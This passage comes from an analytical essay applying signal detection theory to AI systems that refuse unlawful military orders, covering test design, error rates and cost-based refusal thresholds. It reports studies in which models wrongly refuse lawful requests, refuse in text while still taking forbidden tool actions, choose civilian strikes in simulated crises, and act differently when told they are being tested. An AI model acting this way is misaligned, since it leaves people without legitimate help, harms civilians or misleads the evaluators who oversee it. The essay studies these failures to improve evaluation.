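For this reason, nobody should calculate d′ from a correct-refusal rate on one test and a wrongful-refusal rate on another. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99.07% of the prompts that break the law of war and none of the doctrine questions. These rates give a d′ of about 5.4 (after a standard correction for the zero, described below), which would make o3-mini an almost perfect judge of military legality. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test o3-mini, but using their 94.7% for GPT-5 Mini as the wrongful-refusal rate would lower d′ to about 0.7. The higher figure compares responses to blatant crimes with responses to questions that reviewers had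 cleared of violence, so a model could achieve it by refusing violent wording, without any grasp of the law.

### Matched pairs of orders

A better test presents each order in a lawful and an unlawful version that differ only in the facts that determine whether the order is lawful. For example, an officer orders a machine to fire on a hospital. In the lawful version, the patients left last month and an enemy mortar crew is firing from the courtyard. In the unlawful version, the mortar crew left last month and the patients are still inside. Both versions mention a hospital, patients and a mortar crew, so a machine that reacts only to alarming words will treat them alike, and its d′ on such pairs will be 0. If hospitals appeared only in the unlawful half of the test, the same machine would get a high d′.

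No published military test appears to report both error rates on matched orders for a range of models. Mavi and colleagues come closest. They print a lawful counterpart to the violating prompt for three of their rules, and they report the share of benign prompts answered for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65.53%). But the counterparts are loosely matched. They pair the prompt about disguising fighters with one about how troops can clearly distinguish themselves from civilians, so a model could separate the two by the word "disguise".

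A biology benchmark offers a more carefully matched design to copy. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set requests the same protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a potentially dangerous target. They checked that prompts in the three risk classes did not differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one class. They also added 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three of the 19 models tested failed to refuse even these. The results show that a single refusal rate can mislead. Grok 4.20 separated the risk classes best, scoring 0.787 on Youden's J (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate), but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

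A military test could contain 300 such pairs. Half of its orders would then be unlawful, compared with 1% in the example of 10,000 orders. This would not distort either rate, because H depends only on the unlawful orders and F only on the lawful ones. It would distort overall accuracy, which combines results from both kinds of order.

The wrongful-refusal rate on matched pairs will probably be higher than the rate in service, because the lawful order to shell an empty hospital is much harder to judge than an order to resupply a checkpoint. The team should therefore use the matched pairs to measure how well the machine discriminates when the law is difficult, and test it on a separate random sample of ordinary lawful orders to estimate how often it will wrongly refuse its users in service.

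### Counting refusals and deferrals separately

Many machines will do something other than refuse or comply, such as defer the order to a human. The team should count deferrals as a separate output. Suppose a test of 300 matched pairs gives these invented results.

| | Refused | Deferred | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300 unlawful orders** | 240 | 45 | 15 |
| **300 lawful orders** | 24 | 60 | 216 |

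If the team counted deferrals as refusals, the wrongful-refusal rate would be 28%, although the machine refused only 8% of lawful orders outright. If the team counted deferrals as compliance, the wrongful-compliance rate would be 20%, although the machine carried out only 5% of unlawful orders without deferring.

The separate counts also give more information about discrimination. If the machine defers when its evidence is middling, it has two thresholds, a lower one for deferral and a higher one for refusal, and each gives a point on the ROC curve. Refusals alone give H = 0.80 and F = 0.08. Refusals and deferrals together give H = 0.95 and F = 0.28. Both points give a d′ of about 2.2, which suggests the machine uses the same evidence for both decisions. A large difference between the two values might mean it defers for some other reason, such as a faulty sensor.

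Some outputs are harder to classify. FitzGerald and colleagues separate hard refusals from deflections, in which the model changes the subject or gives only a generic reply, and from replies in which it lacks the necessary knowledge. They count blank replies separately because these probably come from a filter around the model, which is easier to remove than the model's own habits. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a hard-refusal rate of 33.5%, but it answered only 46.6% of the veterans' queries, largely because 12.8% of its replies were blank and 6.5% were deflections. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, the provider's filter accounted for 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's apparent over-refusals on one set of harmless prompts. A platoon waiting for support gets none whether the model or the filter refuses, so the filter's refusals belong in the system's total, but the engineers who have to fix the problem need the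 two counted separately.

Automated scoring can introduce errors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reported a refusal rate for GPT-5 mini of 32.8% using a search for refusal phrases, but 20.9% using two judge models that read the whole replies. The rates differed because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. FitzGerald and colleagues found that a judge model alone could also count answers as refusals, because the violent content of a full answer sometimes triggered the judge's safety training. They settled on a search for refusal phrases followed by a judge model. Different judges then agreed on at least 98.6% of replies, but judges can agree and still be wrong, so a person should check a sample.

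### From counts to d′

A perfect score creates a mathematical problem. If the machine refuses every unlawful order in the test, H is 1, z(1) is infinite, and so is d′. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a refusal to each count and one order to each total:

H = (correct refusals + 0.5) / (unlawful orders + 1)

F = (wrongful refusals + 0.5) / (lawful orders + 1)

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies this correction to models' predictions of their own refusals, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to refusals of harmful and harmless requests. The correction has little effect on moderate rates in a large test. A team should still correct the rates of every machine it compares, because correcting only the perfect scores would treat the machines differently.

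In tests by Mavi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 violating prompts, so its corrected H is 322.5/323, or about 0.998. It failed to answer 34.47% of the benign prompts. If all of those failures were refusals, d′ is about 3.4. If the test had contained only 32 violating prompts and the model had refused them all, the corrected H would be about 0.985 and d′ would fall to about 2.6, with no change in the model. When a machine refuses every unlawful order in a test, its d′ depends partly on how many such orders the test contains, and the team needs harder ones to find out how good the machine is.

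Mavi and colleagues also tried a system prompt (standing instructions) that listed acts the law prohibits and requires. With it, the same model answered 94.41% of benign prompts. It gave explained refusals to 98.45% of the violating prompts, so it refused at least that share. These figures imply a d′ of at least 3.7. Only the two rates together show that the model became much more helpful without becoming much more compliant with unlawful requests.

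Every estimate also needs a confidence interval. If a machine refuses 84% of 100 unlawful orders and 16% of 100 lawful ones, its d′ is about 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4. With 300 of each, the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 2.2. Showing that one machine's d′ is higher than another's by only 0.2 would require an even larger test.

These intervals assume that the orders are independent, but the two orders in a matched pair are not. The bootstrap is a simple way to handle this, provided it resamples whole pairs. A computer draws 300 pairs at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates d′. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Blank Image* likewise keeps both replies to a request together when it compares a model's replies under two conditions. If the team runs each order several times because the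 machine's output varies, those runs must also stay together, since repeated runs of one order provide evidence about only that order.

### Several thresholds

A single pair of rates gives only one point on the ROC curve, so the calculated d′ is reliable only if the two bell curves are equally wide. It would be unreliable if, for example, the unlawful curve kept its mean of 2 but had a standard deviation of 1.5, while the lawful curve had a standard deviation of 1.

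| Threshold | H | F | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 2.33 |

The same machine appears to discriminate better as its threshold rises. If one team tested it at a threshold of 1 and another tested an identical copy at 3, their d′ values would differ by 0.66, which is more than many real improvements would produce.

The team can avoid this by measuring H and F at several thresholds. If the machine gives each order a score, such as an estimated probability that it is unlawful, the team can run the test once, save the scores, and count how many lawful and unlawful orders would exceed each possible threshold. The resulting points trace the ROC curve directly, and the team can report the area under it instead of d′. For the machine in the table, the area is about 0.87, compared with 0.92 when the two curves have equal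 width.

Plotting z(H) against z(F) shows whether the equal-width assumption was reasonable. If both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the lawful curve divided by that of the unlawful one. The slope is 1 when the widths are equal, and about 0.67 for the machine in the table.

A machine that outputs only yes or no is harder to test. The team can rerun it under more cautious or more permissive instructions and calculate d′ and c for each version, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does with civilian requests. But new instructions can change how the machine weighs evidence as well as how much it requires, and the points would then lie on different ROC curves.

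### How many unlawful orders a test needs

Suppose a machine carries out none of the 300 unlawful orders in a test. If its true wrongful-compliance rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors. The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a test of n orders finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

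To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the machine would need to receive about 3,000 unlawful orders without complying with any. One wrongful compliance among 300 orders raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would need to test about 470 orders in total, with no second error, to get it back below 1%.

At the example's base rate of 1%, a team would have to collect and label 30,000 real orders to find 300 unlawful ones. That would take far too long, so the team will have to write most of them. If it produces 300 orders by wording ten scenarios 30 ways each, and the machine's response depends only on the scenario, then the test effectively contains ten cases and the upper limit is about 26%.

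Even a large test set can leave individual rules almost untested. Mavi and colleagues used 322 prompts to cover 161 rules, an average of two per rule. A model that refuses both prompts for a rule could still break that rule up to 78% of the time, at the same level of confidence. A team especially worried about one kind of violation, such as attacks on people who are surrendering, should test for it with several hundred orders specific to that violation.

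If a procurement contract limits only the wrongful-compliance rate, the supplier can meet that limit by lowering the refusal threshold until the machine also refuses most lawful orders.

### Answering questions and carrying out orders

The accuracy of all these calculations depends on which behaviour the team counts as refusal. When Mavi and colleagues asked whether soldiers could flog prisoners as a deterrent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that legal and human rights standards do not permit it. They reasonably count this as a refusal, but it is also a correct and helpful answer. A machine ordered to fire has no equivalent reply, because it can explain the law and still release the weapon.

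Language models sometimes refuse a request in text but still carry it out with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful and benign requests as plain chat and with tools, such as functions that make a wire transfer or change a student's grade. They checked whether the models took any of 20 forbidden actions. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. The worst model, Qwen3-14B, refused 75% of all harmful requests in chat but took unsafe actions on 54% of all harmful requests when it had tools. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference. But in *Mind the GAP* (2026), some models refused a request in text while carrying out the forbidden action in the same interaction.

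Tests of a model's actions, like tests of its words, need to measure both error rates. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Command R looked safest because it took unsafe actions on only 11% of harmful requests, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 70B. But it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with Llama's 83%. If every benign request without a tool call counts as a wrongful refusal, d′ is about 1.0 for Command R and 1.5 for Llama. These figures are rough, because a model can answer some benign requests without a tool, but they suggest that Command R looked safer mainly because it used tools less often.

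Military examples show the same pattern. One of Mavi and colleagues' prompts asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a missile-launch function. The models objected, but some still returned partial code. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three models chose actions over many turns in 90 simulated crises. They struck civilian targets in 16.7% to 66.7% of the simulations, depending on the model. One of the three was GPT-4o, which had refused 98.76% of Mavi and colleagues' prompts. Nobody ordered these strikes, so the simulations measure neither wrongful compliance nor wrongful refusal. They do show that a model can recognise a war crime in a question and later choose to commit one in a simulation.

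A team testing a machine that can refuse orders should therefore connect it to a simulated weapon and score what it does with the controls. An order counts as refused only if the machine does not carry it out, whatever it writes.

The machine may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told each model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 with it. A similar cue in a test of orders could therefore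 affect both the measured threshold and the measured discrimination. The team could measure these effects by running the matched pairs with and without an obvious cue, although a capable machine might also notice cues that the team had overlooked.

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that even a good test of the model alone is too narrow. A model that performs acceptably on a fixed set of questions may behave very differently in a targeting cell where people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. They would test the model together with its data, interface, operators, chain of command and pace of operations. For a refusing machine, this could mean a field exercise with simulated weapons and a few planted unlawful orders. An exercise could never include the hundreds of unlawful orders needed to measure a rare error, but it could show whether an officer rewords a refused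 order until the machine accepts it. If so, a refusal that a test of the model alone would count as correct could end in wrongful compliance in practice.

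## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

Tests show which pairs of error rates a machine can reach, but someone still has to choose among them. Wixted notes that a memory test has no right answer for how strong a memory must be before a person calls a face "old". But a machine that refuses orders has a best threshold if someone can specify how bad each error is and how common unlawful orders are.

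### The rule that minimises expected cost

Let W be the cost of a wrongful compliance and R the cost of a wrongful refusal, in the same units, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the evidence gives an order a probability q of being unlawful, complying has an expected cost of qW and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Refusing is cheaper when qW is greater than (1 − q)R, which rearranges to

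q > R/(R + W)

When the two errors are equally bad, the machine should refuse only orders that are more likely than not to be unlawful. If wrongful compliance is 20 times as bad as wrongful refusal (W = 20, R = 1), it should refuse any order whose probability of being unlawful is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Among 21 orders at exactly this probability, on average one is unlawful. Refusing them all then means 20 wrongful refusals, which is as bad as the one wrongful compliance that would result from carrying them all out.

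Refusing an order that is 95% likely to be lawful follows a kind of reasoning that doctors use routinely. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a low probability can still represent high risk if a miss would do very great harm to people. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that judge which patients need emergency care.

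An equivalent rule uses the evidence directly. Before the machine considers the evidence, the odds that an order is unlawful are p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. In the running example these odds are 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem multiplies them by the likelihood ratio L, which is the height of the unlawful curve divided by the height of the lawful curve at the observed evidence value. The machine should refuse when the resulting odds exceed R/W, and therefore when

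L > ((1 − p)/p) × (R/W)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit a general form of this rule, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions, to the 1954 work of Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. For the two bell curves in the example, L at an evidence value x is e^(2x − 2). Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

threshold = 1 + ½ ln[((1 − p)/p) × (R/W)]

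For other values of d′, the 1 becomes d′/2 and the ½ becomes 1/d′. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) derives this equation for the same pair of curves. Since d′/2 is the midpoint between the curves' centres, everything after it in the equation is c.

The values W = 20 and R = 1 are invented, like the rest of the example. They give a required likelihood ratio of 99/20 = 4.95 and a threshold of about 1.80. At that threshold, the machine makes 58 correct refusals, 42 wrongful compliances and 356 wrongful refusals, for a total cost of about 1,197. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 would give total costs of about 1,888, 1,225 and 1,696. Always complying would give a total cost of 2,000, and always refusing would give 9,900.

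The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the operating point, so we can use it to check the answer. At a slope of 4.95, raising the wrongful-refusal rate by one percentage point raises the correct-refusal rate by 4.95 points. The 99 extra wrongful refusals add 99 to the total cost, and the 4.95 extra correct refusals, which save 20 each, subtract 99. A small move in either direction therefore doesn't reduce the total cost.

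| W/R | Refuse above | Threshold | Correct refusals | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.80 | 58 | 42 | 356 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.00 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.16 | 98 | 2 | 5,565 |

The unbiased threshold of 1, where c = 0, is best only if a wrongful compliance is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (W = 99). The two curves have equal height at that threshold, so the evidence there is equally likely under a lawful or an unlawful order, and W has to offset the 99 lawful orders that arrive for every unlawful one.

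The first row, which treats both errors as equally bad, is the worrying one because the most accurate machine in the example carries out 90 of the 100 unlawful orders. Engineers weight the errors this way whenever they tune a system for overall accuracy, since that amounts to minimising the total number of errors.

### What the two costs contain

W is the difference between complying with an unlawful order and refusing it, so it is smaller than the full harm the order does. If soldiers with rifles would kill the villagers anyway, the drone's refusal saves nobody and W is small, apart from any value in the drone not taking part. R is the difference between refusing a lawful order and carrying it out. It is small if another aircraft can take over the mission and large if the platoon has no other support.

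Kaivanto and Steel give a medical example with real cost estimates. A missed case of childhood lead poisoning cost $6,159 in medical care and lost earnings, while a case that doctors detected and treated cost $4,361, so missing a case added $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, which made a miss about 17 times as costly as a false alarm.

Nobody has comparable figures for military orders, but rough ones may be enough. If the true cost ratio is 20 and the team guesses 40, the threshold drops to about 1.45 and the total cost rises to 1,308, about 9% above the minimum. If the team guesses 10, the total cost is about 6% above the minimum. Misjudging the odds of an unlawful order by a factor of two has nearly the same effect, because only the product of those odds and the cost ratio matters.

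Using the same ratio, R, for every order is also a simplification. For fire support to a platoon under attack, a wrongful refusal might be half as bad as a wrongful compliance, so the machine should refuse only if the probability that compliance would be wrongful is above 33%. If the same strike could safely wait an hour, R would be much lower, and so would the threshold.

### How base rates move the threshold

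The machine should refuse at a probability of R/(R + W) whatever the base rate, but the base rate changes how much evidence is needed to reach that probability. With W = 20 and R = 1, the best thresholds for 10,000 orders at three base rates are as follows.

| Base rate | Threshold | Correct refusals | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.96 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 1% | 1.80 | 58 | 42 | 356 |
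| 10% | 0.60 | 919 | 81 | 2,466 |

When one order in a thousand is unlawful, the machine should refuse so rarely that it does little better than one that always complies (its cost is 182, compared with 200). Military law's presumption that orders are lawful has a similar effect to a low p in the formula, since both require strong evidence before a refusal.

Kaivanto and Steel show the same effect in screening for tuberculosis. They keep the costs fixed and assume a test with d′ = 1. At the American base rate of 0.05%, the best threshold wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people. At the 0.87% recorded in one province of Zambia, the best threshold wrongly flags 78% of them. They conclude that a very low base rate can outweigh the effect of even large changes in the costs.

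Institutions often overlook costs and base rates when they set thresholds. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and published no rationale. Clinics then used the same thresholds to diagnose people, although telling a healthy person that they are infected is far worse than discarding a pint of good blood. The thresholds also stayed the same for groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Over that range, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1, even if the costs do not change.

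Using the same threshold for groups with different base rates has moral consequences. Kaivanto and Steel observe that tuberculosis is many times more common in some prisons than outside them, and that applying the general population's threshold to prisoners can be read as placing a lower value on their lives. In the example, a threshold of 1.80 corresponds to W = 20 where 1% of orders are unlawful. In a district where 10% are unlawful, the same threshold corresponds to W = 1.8, so civilians there would get less protection relative to their risk.

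Half the orders in a test set of matched pairs are unlawful, so a machine calibrated to that set will greatly overstate the chance that an order in service is unlawful. At an evidence value of 1.80, an order has an 83% chance of being unlawful in the test and a 4.8% chance among the 10,000. If engineers set the machine to refuse every order above 4.8% without correcting the probabilities, the threshold would fall to about −0.50, and the machine would wrongly refuse about 6,840 of the 9,900 lawful orders. Engineers can correct the probabilities by converting each one to odds and dividing by 99. Detecting a change in the base rate after deployment is a separate problem.

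### Why most refusals will be wrong

At a threshold of 2, the machine refuses 50 unlawful orders and 225 lawful ones, so only about 18% of the orders it refuses are unlawful. That share falls to 14% at the lowest-cost threshold, 1.80, and to 5% at a threshold of 1. The machine does distinguish between the two kinds of order, since at a threshold of 2 it refuses half the unlawful orders and only 2.3% of the lawful ones. Most of the orders it refuses are still lawful because there are 9,900 lawful orders and only 100 unlawful ones.

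Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, worked through the case of a company that screens its employees for HIV at a base rate of about 0.3%. Anyone who tests positive takes a second, more conclusive test, yet six out of seven people who test positive both times do not have the virus. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that warnings of dangerous conditions are often mostly false even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

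A low share of correct refusals therefore does not show that the machine is faulty or that its threshold is too low. With W = 20 and R = 1, the machine that is wrong in 86% of its refusals has a lower cost than it would have at any other threshold with the same evidence. Raising the threshold to 3 would make 54% of refusals correct, but the machine would carry out 84 unlawful orders instead of 42.

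An order that the machine refuses is probably lawful, so an army that disciplined commanders for every refusal would mostly punish the innocent. But some refusals are much stronger evidence than others. An order with an evidence value of exactly 2 has a 7% chance of being unlawful, compared with 36% at a value of 3 and 80% at 4. If the machine reports this probability when it refuses, people can tell a serious warning from a marginal one.

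The people who use the machine will also see mostly wrongful refusals, and they may stop taking it seriously. At a threshold of 1, about one refusal in 20 is correct. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because false alarms were distracting pilots and controllers. Yet buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and did not mention false alarms. If wrongful refusals lead soldiers to bypass the machine, R should include that harm. Doubling R to 2 would raise the best threshold to about 2.15 and cut wrongful refusals from 356 to 158.

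### Probabilities the rule can use

The rule works only if the machine's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the orders it rates as 5% likely to be unlawful are unlawful. High values of W push the threshold down to very low probabilities, where calibration is hard to check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) audited models that return a probability for each of several options and found a calibration failure in the tail of the range, where a very high W puts the threshold.

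Some language models report probabilities that are too coarse for the rule. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each of thousands of emails was phishing. It gave only 11 different values, the lowest being 0, 0.05 and 0.1. A machine that rated orders this way would refuse the same orders whether W was 20, 99 or 1,000 times R, because all three cut-offs fall between 0 and 0.05. Averaging several answers gives a finer scale. For GPT-4o, averaging three answers raised the number of distinct values from 33 to 105.

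A team could instead tell a language model the costs and let it decide. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, the cost ratios implied by the models' choices rose and fell with the ratios in their prompts. But *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models without special training fail even at simple two-way decisions with stated costs. Some errors came from a shift in the model's stated belief and others from misapplying the costs. It seems safer to have the model output a probability and let ordinary software compare it with R/(R + W), since engineers can then check each step separately.

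### Rules for unknown costs or base rates

If nobody can agree on W, the team can use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps one error rate and minimises the other. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the version that matters most here, which caps the rate of misses and minimises false alarms. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that practitioners may find such caps easier to choose and interpret than costs.

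A cap still implies a cost ratio. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best way to meet a cap is to refuse every order whose likelihood ratio exceeds some value, and each such value is also optimal for some W/R. Suppose a commander says the machine may refuse no more than 5% of lawful orders. The threshold is then about 1.64, and the machine makes 64 correct refusals and 495 wrongful ones. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is 3.63, so the cap is equivalent to setting W = 27 and R = 1.

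The two approaches diverge when the base rate changes, because a cap leaves the threshold where it was. Capping the wrongful-compliance rate at 1% corresponds to a W/R of about 1,400 if 1% of orders are unlawful, and about 14,000 if 0.1% are. Keeping the same cap therefore means counting an unlawful killing ten times as heavily in an army that orders fewer of them, which is hard to justify.

The cap must also apply to the right quantity. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measures risk as the share of allowed items that are unsafe. For orders, this would be the share of carried-out orders that are unlawful. In the example, a machine that never refused anything would meet a contract that capped this share at 1%.

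A system that meets a cap on its error rate in testing may exceed it in service. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that if a team tunes the threshold so that the error rate in its sample equals the cap, the true rate has a fair chance of being higher. Bista and colleagues set a 1% cap on the share of legitimate emails that a filter flags. With a threshold tuned in the usual way, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4% of them. Conformal calibration, a more careful method, reduced this to 0.8%, but the filter then caught 87.5% of phishing and spam, down from 93.8%. The method chooses a safer threshold without improving discrimination.

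The team could also use conformal calibration to cap wrongful compliance. It would score 300 unlawful orders and let the machine carry out only orders that score below the third-lowest of those scores. If unlawful orders in service resemble those in the test, this keeps the wrongful-compliance rate at or below 1% on average over repeated calibrations. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit with one particular set of 300, the team would have to use the lowest score instead. Calibration may not hold for cases that differ from those in the test. Brom and Weigang calibrated one model in English to be 95% accurate on the cases it decided alone, and it maintained that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants.

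If the team knows the costs but not the base rate, it can use the minimax threshold, which has the lowest worst-case expected cost. For any fixed threshold, expected cost changes linearly with the base rate, from R times the wrongful-refusal rate when all orders are lawful to W times the wrongful-compliance rate when all are unlawful. At the minimax threshold these two values are equal, so the expected cost is the same at every base rate. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls this an equalizer rule.

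With W = 20 and R = 1, the minimax threshold is about 0.03. The machine then makes 98 correct refusals and about 4,830 wrongful ones, at a cost of about 4,880, four times the minimum. The cost is so high because minimax is equivalent to the best rule for the least favourable base rate, as *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) explains. In the example that rate is about 26%, and few armies would field a machine set for so high a proportion of unlawful orders.

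Minimax is more useful when the range of base rates is restricted. If the team is confident that the base rate lies between 0.1% and 2%, the worst case is 2%, and the best threshold for that rate is about 1.45. At the true rate of 1%, this threshold gives an expected cost only about 10% above the minimum. Unknown costs also need a range, because *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes that costs, unlike the probabilities of the two classes, need not sum to one. If W could be anything from 10 to 100, the worst case is always 100, so minimax always uses the highest value anyone proposes.

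### Whether an unlawful killing can have a cost

Some people will refuse to supply any value for W. The law does not let a commander shoot a prisoner to avoid 20 delayed fire missions, or 2,000, and setting W = 20 seems to set a rate for that exchange. It also treats the victim's life and the army's convenience as amounts of the same thing. Someone under pressure can also lower W once it is a number in a configuration file.

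The rule does not allow the exchange in that form. If the machine is certain that an order is unlawful, refusing has no expected cost, so it refuses no matter how small W is. The costs matter only when the machine cannot tell whether the people in front of it are prisoners or fighters. Soldiers face the same uncertainty, and an army that lets them fire at all accepts some risk that they will kill unlawfully.

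Swets and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure", and that the costs are open to criticism once they are stated. They ask how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one patient who turns out to be violent, and note that no court has ever given a number. Courts and hospitals still detain some people and release others. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the same trade-off in algorithms for airport screening and watch lists.

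When the threshold is left to individual judgement, each person still has to make the trade-off. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. A missed crack can kill aircrew and a false alarm grounds an aircraft, but nobody had decided how to balance the two, and each technician in effect set their own threshold.

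The reply is mathematically sound, but it proves less about morality than it may seem to. Kaivanto and Steel stress that the values implied by a threshold are a rational reconstruction and need not be anyone's actual reasons. In the example, someone who considered a wrongful compliance 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal would choose a threshold of 1.80. Choosing it doesn't imply that the designer thinks a life is worth 20 refusals, or that such a comparison makes sense. But the designer can't claim that the threshold favours neither error.

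Someone who rejects W altogether can still demand a hard limit on wrongful compliance. In the example, such limits have these consequences.

| Limit on wrongful-compliance rate | Threshold | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals | Equivalent W/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 10 | 2,339 | 174 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 5 | 3,576 | 360 |
| 1% | −0.33 | 1 | 6,216 | 1,405 |
| 0.1% | −1.09 | 0.1 | 8,536 | 6,474 |

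Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% prevents four wrongful compliances and adds 2,640 wrongful refusals, or 660 for each compliance prevented. Some of those refusals would leave soldiers without cover or civilians without protection, and people may die as a result. A defender of the hard limit can answer that failing to help someone is not as bad as killing someone unlawfully. That is a good reason for a high W, but it doesn't justify an infinite one unless no number of deaths from refusals could outweigh one unlawful killing.

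A limit of zero would require the machine to refuse all 10,000 orders. This position is coherent, but it amounts to an argument against arming the machine and does not help set the threshold for a machine that is already armed.

A machine that reliably recognises orders with no lawful lookalikes, such as an order to torture a prisoner, can refuse all of them with almost no wrongful refusals. Designers can combine a fixed list of such forbidden acts with a cost-based threshold for everything else. The list would not help with an order to fire on people running towards a bunker, where the curves for lawful and unlawful orders overlap. For those orders, a hard limit becomes practical only if the machine's discrimination improves. At d′ = 4, the 1% limit would mean about 466 wrongful refusals instead of 6,216.

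## Telling a moved threshold from better discrimination

When a change to a machine makes it refuse more unlawful orders, engineers should check whether it also refuses more lawful ones. If it does, the change has probably just lowered the threshold for refusal. If it refuses fewer lawful orders, its discrimination has improved.

Calculating d′ and c before and after the change confirms the diagnosis. Suppose the machine in the example starts with a threshold of 2.

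| | Correct refusals (of 100) | Wrongful refusals (of 9,900) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 50 | 225 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower threshold | 84 | 1,571 | 2 | 0 |
| Better discrimination, same c | 69 | 61 | 3 | 1 |
| Better discrimination, same wrongful-refusal rate | 84 | 225 | 3 | 0.5 |

In the last row c has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the threshold is still 2. This is because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint has moved from 1 to 1.5. A change in c is therefore clear evidence of a moved threshold only if d′ has stayed about the same.

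When the rate of correct refusals rises and the rate of wrongful refusals falls, discrimination has improved, whether or not the underlying distributions are bell curves. Lowering the threshold can't reduce wrongful refusals and raising it can't increase correct ones, so no movement along the old ROC curve could improve both rates. When both rates rise, the diagnosis depends on d′, which assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. If they may not be, the team should compare whole ROC curves.

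The gap between the two rates is a poor substitute for d′. In the table, lowering the threshold widens the gap from 48 to 68 percentage points while d′ stays the same. The team should also give the machine the same orders before and after the change, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference in d′.

### What instructions change

The easiest way to change how a language model treats orders is to rewrite its system prompt. In November 2026 Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth published an experiment on what such rewriting achieves, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority:

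- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- following the highest-ranking instruction
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- giving safe partial help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each family of prompts had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. Among the prompts that instructed the model to refuse, the vague ones only told it to put safety first, the explicit ones described which requests to refuse, and the clearest also explained what to do in doubtful cases.

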